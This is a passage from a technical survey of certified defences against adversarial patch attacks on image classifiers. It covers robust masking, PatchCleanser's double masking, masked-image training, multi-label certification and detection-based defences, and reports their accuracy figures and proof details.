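Clean accuracy is lowest at *T* = 0.2, where the method masks only some of the time. This is probably because a class with concentrated evidence then loses the window with the most evidence, while a class with the same amount of evidence spread more thinly keeps all of it. On CIFAR-10 the drop is larger, from 84.5% at *T* = 0 to 80.5% at *T* = 0.2, and certified accuracy falls from 47.3% to 14.8%.

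The certified accuracies for thresholds between 0 and 1 may be too high, because the proof has a gap there. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker's best move against the true class is always to erase its evidence. The row of ten gives a counterexample at *T* = 0.3:

- **What the test computes.** After the patch erases 6 of the true class's 30 points, its best remaining pair of features holds 6 of 24 points, or 25%. This is below the threshold, so the mask deletes nothing and the floor is 24. The wrong class with 2 points per feature has a ceiling of 16/0.7, or about 22.9, so the test certifies the image.
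- **What the attacker can do.** The attacker gives the true class 7 points in one attacked feature and 0 in the other. The 7 and its clean neighbour's 3 make up 10 of 31 points, or 32%. The mask deletes them, leaving the true class with 21 points. The attacker also gives the wrong class 3.4 points in each attacked feature. These amount to 29.8% of its total, so the mask leaves them alone. The wrong class wins with 22.8 points.

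Subtracting the second window from the floor, whether or not its share exceeds the threshold, closes the gap. The floor is then 18, which is valid for every *T*, and the test rejects this image. The gap doesn't affect the default setting of 0 or the 86.7% in the table. Closing it could only lower the figures for the thresholds in between, which strengthens the case for *T* = 0.

### Clipping and the size of the patch

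The floor also depends on the first step of the algorithm, which replaces negative evidence with zero. Without this step, the attacker could give the true class −100 points in each of the two attacked features. The mask removes the highest evidence, so it would delete two clean features and leave the true class with 24 − 6 − 200 = −182 points. The step only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images. In tests without masking, BagNet-17's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.5% on ImageNette and from 85.4% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10. The evidence needs no upper limit, because the mask limits the effect of large values.

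The window must be at least as large as the area of features the patch can corrupt. Suppose the patch in the row of ten reaches three features but the mask covers only two. The attacker puts 100 points for the wrong class into each feature, the mask deletes 200, and the remaining 100 are enough for that class to win. A slightly larger patch can therefore remove the guarantee.

A cautious defender would choose a larger window than necessary. Xiang and colleagues measured how much this reduces performance on ImageNette with BagNet-17. Patch sizes are percentages of the image's pixels.

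| Largest patch the mask allows for | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% | – | – |
| 2% | 95.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | – |
| 3% | 94.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| 4.5% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

Sizing the mask for a 4.5% patch when the real patch covers 1% of the image lowers certified accuracy by 3 points. A certificate against a 3% patch also holds against a 1% patch, so a mask sized for 3% certifies at least 83.0% of images against the smaller patch. The table gives a higher figure, 87.1%, because Xiang and colleagues use a tighter proof when the mask is larger than the attacked window.

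The tighter proof uses the fact that a large mask covering the whole attacked window also deletes some clean features. Let *c* be the most clean evidence that any mask position containing the attacked window can delete. That position is one of the candidates, so with *T* = 0 the mask deletes at least *e* + *c*, and the wrong class's ceiling falls from *t* to *t* − *c*.

In the row of ten, suppose the mask covers three features and the patch reaches two. The wrong class with 2 points per feature has a ceiling of 16 − 2 = 14. The true class loses 6 points to the patch and 9 to the mask, which leaves a floor of 15. The floor is above the ceiling, so the test certifies the image. If the patch reached three features, the ceiling would still be 14 but the floor would be 12, and the test would not certify the image.

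The window can also be rectangular, because the window formula applies separately to width and height. On ImageNette, Xiang and colleagues tried nine patch shapes, from 16 × 144 through 48 × 48 to 144 × 16, each covering 2,100 to 2,300 pixels. Certified accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 80.7%, whereas wide, short patches almost completely defeat a vote over vertical bands. However, they matched the mask to each patch's shape. A 16 × 144 patch can affect 4 × 20 features, and the same patch turned on its side can affect 20 × 4. A single window that covers both would have to be 20 × 20, which is 400 of BagNet-17's 676 features.

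The proof has no built-in limit on patch size. A 96 × 96 patch covers 18% of the photograph and can reach 196 features, yet the defence still certified 50.7% of ImageNette images, with 91.1% clean accuracy. A 192 × 192 patch can reach all the features, and the defence then does no better than a random guess.

Robust masking assumes a single window, so an attacker with two patches in different places can fill two windows while the mask deletes only one. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a certified defence for networks that locate objects in images, also describes robust masking as having limited robustness against several patches. Xiang and colleagues suggest treating the patches as one region containing them all, but this region becomes too large if the patches are far apart.

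PatchGuard also suggests masking individual features, wherever they lie, starting with those that hold the most evidence, up to the number that all the patches together can reach. This leaves the upper bound for wrong classes unchanged but usually reduces the lower bound for the true class, because its 36 strongest features hold at least as much evidence as any 6 × 6 window, and often more.

### Why deleting clean features does little harm

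With *T* = 0, robust masking deletes part of every clean image's evidence, yet clean accuracy stays high. To find out why, Xiang and colleagues deleted a window of an undefended BagNet-17's features on clean ImageNette photographs, trying every position and deleting the same window for all classes. Deleting a 6 × 6 window lowered accuracy, averaged over all positions, from 95.9% to 95.8%. At least one position gave a wrong label for 7.3% of the images, but the network mislabelled 4.1% even with nothing deleted. On average, deleting a window changed the prediction at only 0.4% of the positions, or fewer than 2 of the 441.

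Robust masking is milder than this experiment because each rival class also loses its own best window, not just its evidence in the true class's best window. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat the 7.3% as an upper limit on the errors that masking would cause.

Certifying an image is harder than classifying it correctly when it is clean. The true class must still have the highest score after losing two windows of evidence, one to the patch and one to the mask, while each other class loses only one. This is why certified accuracy is only 86.7% when clean accuracy is 95.0%.

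Deletion harms classification more when images are small. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabelled 14.6% of the images when nothing was deleted, and 27.0% for at least one position of a deleted 6 × 6 window.

Training can make a network less dependent on the window with the most evidence for the true class. After normal training, Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet for another 20 passes through the data, masking that 6 × 6 window each time. Certified accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% against a 2% patch on ImageNette, and from 31.7% to 47.3% against a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose by about a percentage point on both datasets. Xiang and colleagues couldn't do the same for the version of PatchGuard that classifies bands, because processing every band at each training step would take too long.

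The kind of evidence that robust masking adds up also affects the results. It can be raw scores, confidences (scores converted into shares that sum to 1 across the classes) or votes. These are the results on ImageNette against a 2% patch.

| Evidence | BagNet-17, clean | BagNet-17, certified | Bands, clean | Bands, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 95.0% | 86.7% | 92.1% | 68.9% |
| Confidences | 87.9% | 77.9% | 92.1% | 79.9% |
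| Votes | 85.8% | 74.1% | 91.8% | 79.4% |

Whether raw scores or votes work better depends on how the network was trained. BagNet learns to label an image from the average of its raw local scores, so a local score can be useful even when that feature alone would give the wrong label. Converting the score into a vote discards this information. The band classifier learns to label each band separately, and its training does not make the raw scores of different bands suitable for adding up.

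### Earlier defences as special cases

Xiang and colleagues present PatchGuard as a framework that combines any network with small receptive fields and any secure aggregation. They count BagCert as an instance of it. Two other defences are special cases with *T* set to 1, which switches off the mask. Using raw scores as evidence and replacing the clipping at zero with the tanh function gives Clipped BagNet. Using votes from bands as evidence gives de-randomized smoothing, because averaging votes ranks the classes in the same order as counting them.

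These settings reproduce the earlier classifiers but not their guarantees, because PatchGuard's proof covers only the versions with masking. Its lemma gives no upper bound at *T* = 1, and its lower bound assumes that evidence is never negative, whereas tanh can approach −1. Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing therefore still need their own proofs, which rely on the 2*k* margin.

Masking substantially raises BagNet's certified accuracy. Against a 3% patch on ImageNette, PatchGuard certifies 83.0% of the images and Clipped BagNet certifies 45.9%, although their clean accuracy is almost the same (94.8% and 94.9%). Xiang and colleagues attribute the gap to both masking and their special training. On ImageNette, masking seems to account for most of it, since PatchGuard with normal training certifies 83.8% against a 2% patch, compared with 60.9% for Clipped BagNet.

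Masking improves accuracy only slightly for bands. Adding it to de-randomized smoothing raised certified accuracy from 79.1% to 79.9% on ImageNette against a 2% patch, and from 56.2% to 57.7% on CIFAR-10 against a 5 × 5 patch. Xiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to robust masking's use of position, since the corrupted votes are all next to one another.

The row of eleven votes from the previous section fails the 2*k* rule, but robust masking certifies the image. Wherever the attacked window of three lies, six correct and two wrong votes remain outside it, and the mask deletes at most two of those correct votes. The true class therefore keeps at least four votes, while the wrong class has at most two.

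Metzen and Yatsura also use position in BagCert, whose test requires a lead of more than *k* votes outside the attacked window. Robust masking with *T* = 0, applied to the same votes, certifies every image that passes this test, because the mask can remove at most *k* votes from the true class. It can certify more images if the true class never has all the votes in a clean window. But if the true class has every vote in both the attacked window and the window that the mask deletes, it loses 2*k* votes, and the condition becomes the 2*k* rule. Neighbouring bands share most of their pixels and probably tend to agree, which would explain the small gain.

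*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies the idea to a group of classifiers that decide by majority. For each patch region, its method, MajorCert, lists the labels that a patch there could make each classifier return. It then checks whether every combination of those labels gives the same majority label. If so, it can certify the image even if a patch in that region could fool some of the classifiers.

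## Masking the image itself: PatchCleanser and double masking

Small receptive fields make the proofs possible but weaken the classifier. In 2021, the best certified defence of this kind labelled about 55% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, while undefended networks reached 80% to 90%. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) masked the pixels instead of the features. Their defence blanks out regions of the photograph, gives each masked copy to an ordinary classifier and compares the labels. A mask that covers the whole patch removes its influence however wide the receptive fields are, so the defence works with any classifier. With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image.

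The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so it makes many copies of the image and masks each in a different place. At least one copy will be free of the patch, but the attacker may control the labels of all the others, and the defender can't tell which copy is clean. An earlier defence, Minority Reports, used disagreement among the copies only to raise an alarm. PatchCleanser applies a second round of masks to find out which copy to trust.

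### Masks that cover every patch

In a covering mask set, at least one mask completely covers each allowed patch. Partial cover isn't enough, because the attacker's uncovered pixels could still change the label.

Consider one dimension first. The image has *n* pixels, the patch covers *p*, each mask covers *m*, and neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart. A patch that starts at pixel *a* lies inside a mask that starts at pixel *i* exactly when

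*a* − (*m* − *p*) ≤ *i* ≤ *a*.

This range contains *m* − *p* + 1 whole numbers. If the masks start no more than that many pixels apart, one of them always starts inside the range. The smallest mask that works is therefore

m = p + s − 1.

The last mask ends at the far edge of the image, even if that makes the last step shorter than *s*. For a six-pixel image and a two-pixel patch, a stride of 1 requires two-pixel masks at five positions, while a stride of 2 requires three-pixel masks at only three positions (0, 2 and 3).

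In practice, the defender starts from the number of masks, *k*, that their compute budget allows. The patch can start at *n* − *p* + 1 positions, and each mask covers the patch at *s* of them, so *k* masks are enough if *s* = ⌈(*n* − *p* + 1)/*k*⌉.

A 32-pixel patch has 193 possible starting positions along each axis of a 224-pixel image. With six masks per axis, the stride is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. Using the same positions vertically gives 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels. Each mask covers 8% of the image, compared with 2% for the patch.

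Fewer masks have to be larger, as these figures for the same patch show.

| Positions per axis | Stride | Mask size | Number of masks | Share of the image under one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128 × 128 | 4 | 33% |
| 3 | 65 | 96 × 96 | 9 | 18% |
| 4 | 49 | 80 × 80 | 16 | 13% |
| 6 | 33 | 64 × 64 | 36 | 8% |
| 193 | 1 | 32 × 32 | 37,249 | 2% |

The masks in a set can have different shapes, which helps when the defender doesn't know the shape of the patch. PatchGuard needs one window large enough for both a tall patch and a wide one, but PatchCleanser can use separate tall and wide masks. Xiang and colleagues show that six shapes are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of a 224 × 224 image, from 1 × 224 pixels to 224 × 1. For example, a rectangle 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, because 6 × 84 pixels would exceed 1%, so a 12 × 83 shape covers it. The defender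 builds a mask set for each of the six shapes and combines them. On 500 ImageNet photographs, this defence certified 49.8% against any such rectangle, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be a square. A set can also contain groups of masks, to cover several patches at once.

### The double-masking procedure

PatchCleanser labels an image as follows:

1. Make one copy of the image for each mask in the covering set, and classify every copy.
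2. If all the copies get the same label, return it.
3. Otherwise, find the label that most copies get, called the majority label. Every copy with a different label is a dissenter.
4. Take a dissenter, keep its mask in place and add each mask of the set in turn. If all of these two-mask copies get the same label, return that label. If they disagree, discard the dissenter and take the next one.
5. If no dissenter passes, return the majority label.

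The masks added in step 4 include the one already in place. Adding it again leaves the dissenter unchanged, so that copy gets the same label. A dissenter can therefore pass only if all its two-mask copies get that label.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and a patch makes the classifier answer "cat". With 36 masks, 34 of the masked copies might get "cat", one "dog" and one "fox". The "dog" copy is the one whose mask covers the patch. A second mask can hide only clean parts of that copy, so all 36 two-mask copies get "dog", and the defence returns "dog". The "fox" copy still shows some of the patch. When a second mask covers the patch, the label changes to "dog", so the labels differ across the two-mask copies and the defence discards "fox".

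A simple vote over the first-round labels would fail. For most patch positions, exactly one of the 36 masks covers the whole patch, so the attacker may control the other 35 labels. The second round can recover the correct label even if only one first-round mask produces it.

### Why the procedure recovers the label

Xiang and colleagues prove that double masking returns the correct label for every patched version of an image if two conditions hold. First, for every allowed patch, the mask set must contain a mask that covers it completely. Second, the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks.

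Any allowed patch fits inside at least one mask, *M*. The attacked image and the clean image differ only inside the patch, so applying *M* to both makes them identical. Every copy of the attacked image that includes *M*, alone or with another mask, is therefore the same as a masked copy of the clean image, which the classifier labels correctly.

- **All first-round copies agree.** One of them is the copy with *M*, which has the correct label. The label they all share is therefore correct.
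- **A dissenter has a wrong label.** The second round adds *M* to it at some point, and the resulting copy gets the correct label. The copy that repeats the dissenter's own mask keeps the wrong label. The copies disagree, so the defence discards this dissenter.
- **A dissenter has the correct label.** If it passes, the defence returns the correct label. If it fails, the defence moves on, and the remaining question is whether the majority label could then win wrongly. It can't, because if the majority label is wrong, the copy with *M* is itself a dissenter. All its two-mask copies include *M* and get the correct label, so it passes.

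The defence returns the majority label only when every minority prediction has failed the second round of masking. By the previous argument, this can't happen if the majority label is wrong, so the fallback is safe too.

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or what the patch shows. With 36 masks, the defender checks the labels of 666 different masked copies to certify an image: 36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair.

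Xiang and colleagues also give a faster second round, called challenger masking, which the same test certifies. It picks one copy as the champion and another with a different label as the challenger, then classifies the image with both masks in place. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger replaces the champion. Otherwise the challenger is eliminated. This repeats until only one label remains. The copy with *M* is never eliminated, because any image that includes *M* gets the correct label. Certified accuracy is the same as in double masking, but clean accuracy is slightly lower, because a dissenter with the wrong label on an uncertified clean image has to pass fewer checks.

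Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, propose dropping the second round of masking. They arrange the masks so that *k* of them cover each possible patch. If the masked copies disagree and exactly *k* of them share a label, the defence returns that label; otherwise it returns the majority label. They claim up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. However, covering each patch *k* times isn't enough to make this rule secure. Suppose *k* is 4, and the four copies without the patch get "dog". If the attacker can steer the other copies so that one more gets "dog", four get "fox" and the rest get "cat", the rule returns "fox", because that is the label with exactly four copies. A certificate for this rule would have to exclude such attacks, as PatchCleanser does with its second round.

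### What the classifier has to withstand

PatchCleanser's proof works with any classifier, but the classifier must still recognise the object with any two masks applied. This depends largely on the object's size.

Suppose a 224 × 224 photograph shows a bird on a branch, and the bird fits into a box 60 pixels wide and 30 high. Two neighbouring masks in the same row start at most 33 pixels apart and together usually cover a strip 97 pixels wide and 64 high. By the same reasoning as for patches, any object up to 97 − 33 + 1 = 65 pixels wide and 32 high is completely hidden by at least one such pair, wherever it is. The bird is therefore hidden in at least one of the 666 copies, where the classifier sees only the branch and the sky. If it predicts the wrong species for that copy, the image fails the test, even if the label is right in every copy where the bird is visible.

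An object that fills a square of 160 × 160 pixels, about half the photograph, is much safer. Two masks can hide at most 8,192 of its 25,600 pixels, or 32%. The image can still fail certification if the masks hide the part that distinguishes the object from a similar class. When Xiang and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs by the size of the marked objects, certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects.

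Larger patches make the requirement harder to meet for every object. For a patch of 112 × 112 pixels, which covers a quarter of the photograph, each of the 36 masks is 130 × 130 pixels, and two of them together can cover 65% of the image. PatchCleanser still certified 20.5% of ImageNet photographs against a patch of this size.

Some images that fail the test are still safe, because the classifier may err only on a pair of masks that no attacker can exploit. Xiang and colleagues compared certificates with attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using patches designed against the undefended vision transformer. With 200 steps of optimisation and ten random locations, the attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0% and PatchCleanser's to 69.9%. PatchCleanser certified 63.6% of the photographs, so only 6.3% were classified correctly under this attack without being certified. A weaker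 attack, with 100 steps and one location, left PatchCleanser's accuracy at 77.2%.

### Training on masked images

Ordinary training photographs rarely contain blank squares, so a network may misclassify a masked copy even when a person can easily see what it shows. Training the network on masked images can reduce these errors without affecting the proof, which holds for any classifier.

Xiang and colleagues trained with random cutout, an existing method that blanks out squares at random places in an image while keeping the correct label. They put two 128 × 128 pixel squares on each 224 × 224 training image. These are the certified accuracies with and without cutout, against a 2% patch on ImageNette and ImageNet and a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10. ResMLP is a network that mixes information across the image without convolutions or self-attention.

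| Classifier | Training | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ordinary | 88.1% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| ResNet | random cutout | 94.4% | 53.0% | 78.8% |
| Vision transformer | ordinary | 94.2% | 59.4% | 77.5% |
| Vision transformer | random cutout | 96.4% | 62.1% | 89.1% |
| ResMLP | ordinary | 91.3% | 53.1% | 62.0% |
| ResMLP | random cutout | 95.3% | 53.8% | 78.0% |

Clean accuracy hardly fell, and for ResNet on CIFAR-10 it rose from 94.3% to 97.8%. The most extreme case was SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser with a ResNet labelled 96.6% of the clean images correctly but certified only 0.9% of them. Cutout raised the certified figure to 65.3%.

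The vision transformer did best in both conditions on all three datasets in the table, although the undefended networks differ much less in clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues say this is because transformers are less sensitive to missing pixels.

Networks often classify images correctly when random squares are masked, but a single pair of masks that causes an error is enough to lose the certificate. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, noticed that networks trained with random cutout still mislabelled masked copies in which the object was only partly hidden. They therefore trained the network on the masks that gave the highest loss at that point in training. The loss is a number that rises as the network's confidence in the correct label falls.

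Finding the worst pair among 36 masks would take 666 runs of the network for every training image. Saha and colleagues' greedy cutout first finds the single mask with the highest loss, then keeps it in place and looks for the worst second mask. This takes 36 + 35 = 71 runs but may miss the worst pair, because two masks that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

Their preferred version takes 26 runs by using masks of two sizes. For a 39 × 39 pixel patch, which covers 3% of the image, three positions per axis give 9 large masks of 100 × 100 pixels, and six positions per axis give 36 small masks of 69 × 69. Four small masks together cover the same area as one large mask. The method tries the 9 large masks, picks the worst, and then tries only the 4 small masks that make it up. It leaves the worst small mask in place and repeats the search to find a second. Each training image yields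 two masked versions, one with a pair of large masks and one with a pair of small masks.

The next table compares the two kinds of training for a vision transformer with 36 masks. The patch covers 3% of the image on ImageNet and ImageNette and 2.4% on the other datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Certified, random cutout | Certified, greedy cutout | Clean, random cutout | Clean, greedy cutout |
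|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.1% | 62.3% | 83.1% | 82.0% |
| ImageNette | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 92.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.1% | 74.5% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| SVHN | 67.5% | 76.8% | 97.2% | 97.1% |

Unlike random cutout, greedy cutout uses the same masks as the certification test and picks the hardest ones. To separate these two effects, Saha and colleagues also trained on masks drawn at random from the certification sets. This gave 58.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as ordinary random cutout, so greedy cutout's improvement comes from picking hard masks.

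Saha and colleagues also tried covering the regions that contributed most to the network's decision, as measured by Grad-CAM heat maps. For a ResNet on ImageNet, this certified 51.1% of images, compared with 50.3% for random certification masks and 56.6% for greedy cutout. They had expected the heat maps to miss some of the hardest masks, because a mask also adds long straight edges to the image, and these can mislead the network wherever they fall.

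Searching all 666 pairs wasn't clearly better than the search that needs less compute. On CIFAR-10, it led to slightly more certified images with a ResNet (85.1% against 84.3%) but fewer with a vision transformer (89.5% against 92.0%). The worst pair often hides the whole object, so the network may learn little from that image about recognising partly hidden objects.

### Images with several labels

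A multi-label classifier lists every kind of object it finds in an image. *PatchDEMUX* extends certified defences to this task by treating each label as a separate yes/no problem, such as whether the image contains a dog. With PatchCleanser as the underlying defence, it runs double masking for each label. The classifier predicts all the labels for a masked copy at once, so the labels can share the same copies.

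Clean accuracy and certified accuracy don't suit this task, because an answer can be partly right. Precision is the share of reported objects that are in the image, and recall is the share of objects in the image that the classifier reports. To get guaranteed values for both, PatchDEMUX assumes the worst about every label without a proof, counting an object that is present as missed and one that is absent as falsely reported.

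Counting each label separately is too pessimistic when the attacker has only one patch. Suppose an image shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three labels has a full certificate. Counted separately, all three could be lost, so the guaranteed recall is zero. But a patch might be able to hide the dog or the bicycle only from the bottom left corner, and the people only from near the top. One patch can't be in both places, so at least one label is still detected and the guaranteed recall is one third.

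To use this, the defender needs a certificate for each patch location. The proof of double masking already provides one, because for a patch inside the mask *M* it relies only on masked copies that include *M*. If the classifier answers correctly for *M* alone and for every pair that contains *M*, no patch inside *M* can change the label, even if other pairs fail. For each mask, PatchDEMUX counts the labels that a patch there might change, and the largest count is an upper bound on how many labels a patch can change.

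The main tests used MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, and PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds. The classifier was a vision transformer, and the defence used 36 masks against a patch covering about 2% of the image. A classifier that reports more objects may also make more false reports, so the results are average precision scores, which average precision over a range of recall levels.

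| | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean images | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Defended, clean images | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| Guaranteed under attack | 44.9% | 56.0% |

The guaranteed figure on MS-COCO would be 41.8% without the location argument. The 44.9% may still be too low, because it combines the worst patch location for missed objects with the worst for false reports, and a single patch may not be able to cause both effects at full strength. The guarantee is 46.0% against an attacker who only tries to hide objects and 49.5% against one who only tries to cause false reports.

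Training on masked images also helps here, raising guaranteed average precision on MS-COCO by 6 to 7 points. Greedy cutout did almost a point better than random cutout. The remaining gap between clean and guaranteed performance is probably due to the many small objects in MS-COCO, which a pair of masks can easily hide. Small objects are common in scenes with several labels.

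## Detecting a patch instead of recovering the label

PatchCleanser needs a second round of masking to decide which masked copy's prediction to trust. A defence that only has to raise an alarm can stop after the first round, because disagreement among the predictions already suggests a patch. With 36 masks, certifying an image then takes 36 masked copies instead of 666, and the classifier has to be correct with one mask applied instead of two. However, the user sometimes gets an alarm without a reliable label.

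### Wrong labels and changed labels

A detection defence consists of a classifier *f*, which labels every image, and a warning function, which raises an alarm or stays silent. Researchers use two definitions of a certificate for a clean image *x* with the correct label *y*. Both make a promise about every patched version x′ in A(x):

- wrong-label detection: if *f*(x′) ≠ *y*, the defence raises an alarm on x′
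- changed-label detection: if *f*(x′) ≠ *f*(*x*), the defence raises an alarm on x′

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly, *f*(*x*) equals *y* and the two guarantees are the same. They differ when the clean image already has the wrong label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cliff warning sign that the classifier reads as "no speed limit". The defence raises an alarm on the clean photograph, but an attacker adds a patch that stops the alarm and keeps the wrong label. Changed-label detection allows this because the label hasn't changed. Wrong-label detection rules it out and also requires an alarm on the clean photograph, since an attacker may leave every pixel as it was.

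Certified accuracy doesn't show the difference, because it counts only images given the correct label. The network in Zhou and colleagues' main tests mislabelled 8,751 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

Neither definition limits false alarms. A defence that raises an alarm on every image meets both and certifies every image, so a detection defence's certified accuracy means little without its alarm rate.

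### The one-mask rule

Most detection defences use some form of the same rule. The defence classifies the whole image and then one masked copy for each mask in a covering mask set, and it raises an alarm if any copy gets a different label from the whole image. Xiang and colleagues designed the covering mask set so that at least one mask hides the entire patch. Zhou and colleagues still describe masking-based detection this way in *MRCert*.

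The rule gives wrong-label detection for every clean image *x* whose masked copies all get the correct label *y*. Suppose the classifier mislabels a patched version x′, and let *M* be a mask that hides the whole patch. As in PatchCleanser's proof, x′ and *x* are identical once *M* is applied, so the classifier gives the masked copy of x′ the label *y*. This differs from its label for x′, so the defence raises an alarm, even if the attacker controls the labels of all the other masked copies.

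The proof relies on the one masked copy that hides the patch. Even if only some masked copies of the clean image have the correct label, an attacker can't make the defence accept a wrong label by putting the patch inside a mask that gives the correct one. But a patch inside a mask that gives a wrong label may go undetected. Suppose a classifier labels a 50 km/h sign correctly but labels one masked copy "100". If the attacker puts the patch inside that mask and designs it so that the whole image and all the other copies also give "100", the labels all agree and the defence accepts the wrong speed limit without an alarm.

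When the classifier labels a clean image correctly, the one-mask rule certifies the image exactly when it raises no alarm. The share of clean images that are labelled correctly but raise a false alarm is therefore the clean accuracy minus the certified accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' test on German traffic signs, the network labelled 97.5% of clean signs correctly, and the rule certified 74.3% against a 2% patch. Another 23.2% were labelled correctly but raised an alarm, which is almost one in four of the correctly labelled signs.

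### From blocks of masks to vision transformers

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses masks slightly larger than the patch. For a 5 × 5 patch, it moves a 7 × 7 mask across the image one pixel at a time, so nine neighbouring mask positions, in a 3 × 3 block, hide any given patch. In the simplest version of the defence, a block votes for a label if the classifier gives that label to all nine of its masked copies of the image, and otherwise abstains. If two blocks vote for different labels, the defence raises an alarm.

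If every block of a clean image votes for the correct label, no patch can produce a wrong label without an alarm. The block that hides the patch still votes for the correct label, so a vote for any other label creates a disagreement, which triggers the alarm. Using blocks reduces false alarms because a single copy with a different prediction only makes a few blocks abstain. The full version also ignores the least confident of the nine copies in a block and compares the average confidence of the rest with a threshold.

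Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but certifies fewer images. McCoyd and colleagues count a false alarm as an error, so it lowers their clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a high threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, while a low one gave 78.8% and 77.6%. The network alone reached 92.5% clean accuracy, so most of the loss at the low threshold probably came from false alarms. Certified accuracy at both settings was higher than the 30.3% that Chiang and colleagues achieved with interval bounds, although their certificates guaranteed the correct label.

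Placing a mask at every pixel position requires 26 × 26 = 676 masked copies of each CIFAR-10 image. The same scheme for a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 photograph would require 36,481 copies. McCoyd and colleagues suggested moving larger masks in larger steps, but tested only small images.

PatchGuard++ (Xiang et al., 2021) applies the masks to the feature map instead of the pixels. The network, BagNet-33, processes the image once, and only the final step runs again for each mask. A mask of 8 × 8 features is enough to remove the influence of a patch of 32 × 32 pixels.

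PatchGuard++ ignores masked predictions whose confidence is below a threshold τ, and raises an alarm only when a confident masked prediction disagrees with the label of the whole image. It certifies a clean image only if every masked prediction is correct and confident. The prediction from the mask that covers the corrupted features then remains correct and confident under attack, so a wrong label for the whole image always raises an alarm.

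With a higher threshold τ, PatchGuard++ raises fewer alarms but certifies fewer images. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.3 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 45.4% and reduced clean accuracy, which counts alarms as errors, from 62.9% to 56.1%. PatchGuard, which recovers the label, reached 26.0% certified accuracy and 54.6% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard++ reached 76.3% certified accuracy, close to Minority Reports' best, using about a hundredth of the computation.

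ScaleCert, also from 2021, compresses the network to save computation. It certified 55.4% of ImageNet photographs, but Zhou and colleagues note that its guarantee isn't deterministic, which makes it weaker than the other defences' guarantees.

BagNet's small receptive fields still limited its accuracy. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) applied the one-mask rule to a vision transformer, which uses information from the whole image. For each masked prediction, it stops other tokens from attending to the tokens in one region, rather than blanking out pixels, so nothing in that region can influence the result. If the transformer cuts the image into 16-pixel squares, a 32 × 32 patch can touch at most 3 × 3 of them. The method needs no extra training, because transformers still classify well when squares are missing.

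PatchCensor takes its label from the unmasked prediction. Huang and colleagues ignore alarms when they compute clean accuracy, so the figure stays at the undefended transformer's 81.8% on ImageNet. It can't be compared directly with the clean accuracies of Minority Reports and PatchGuard++. Huang and colleagues report 67.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch in their abstract, while Zhou and colleagues list 69.4% in their comparison.

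ViP (2022) uses the same rule with a masked autoencoder, a transformer first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. That training probably makes it better at recognising masked copies. Its published clean accuracy is 83.7% and its certified accuracy is 74.6%. The guarantees of PatchCensor and ViP cover the detection of patches that change the network's label, so they offer little protection for photographs that the network already mislabels.

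### Checking two recovery defences against each other

An alarm from any of these defences leaves the user without a trustworthy label, even if the patch hasn't changed the label. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is designed so that, for some images, an attack can neither change the label nor trigger an alarm. It runs two recovery defences, one that takes a vote over small pieces of the image and one that masks regions as PatchCleanser does. It returns the label from one and checks it against the result of the other.

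To certify detection, CrossCert works out, for each patch region, which wrong labels an attacker could force from each of its two defences. If no patch in that region could force the same wrong label from both, a wrong label from either one means their outputs differ, which signals a possible attack.

A stricter certificate, which Zhou and colleagues call unwavering, guarantees that every patched version gets the same label as the clean image and raises no alarm. It requires, among other things, that both of CrossCert's recovery defences certify the clean image with the same label. With a vision transformer, up to 44.7% of ImageNet qualified, as did 52.5% of CIFAR-100 and 78.8% of CIFAR-10. On detection alone, CrossCert certified 64.8% of ImageNet, less than ViP, and it is slower because it has to run both defences.

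### HiCert and the confidence of the copies that disagree

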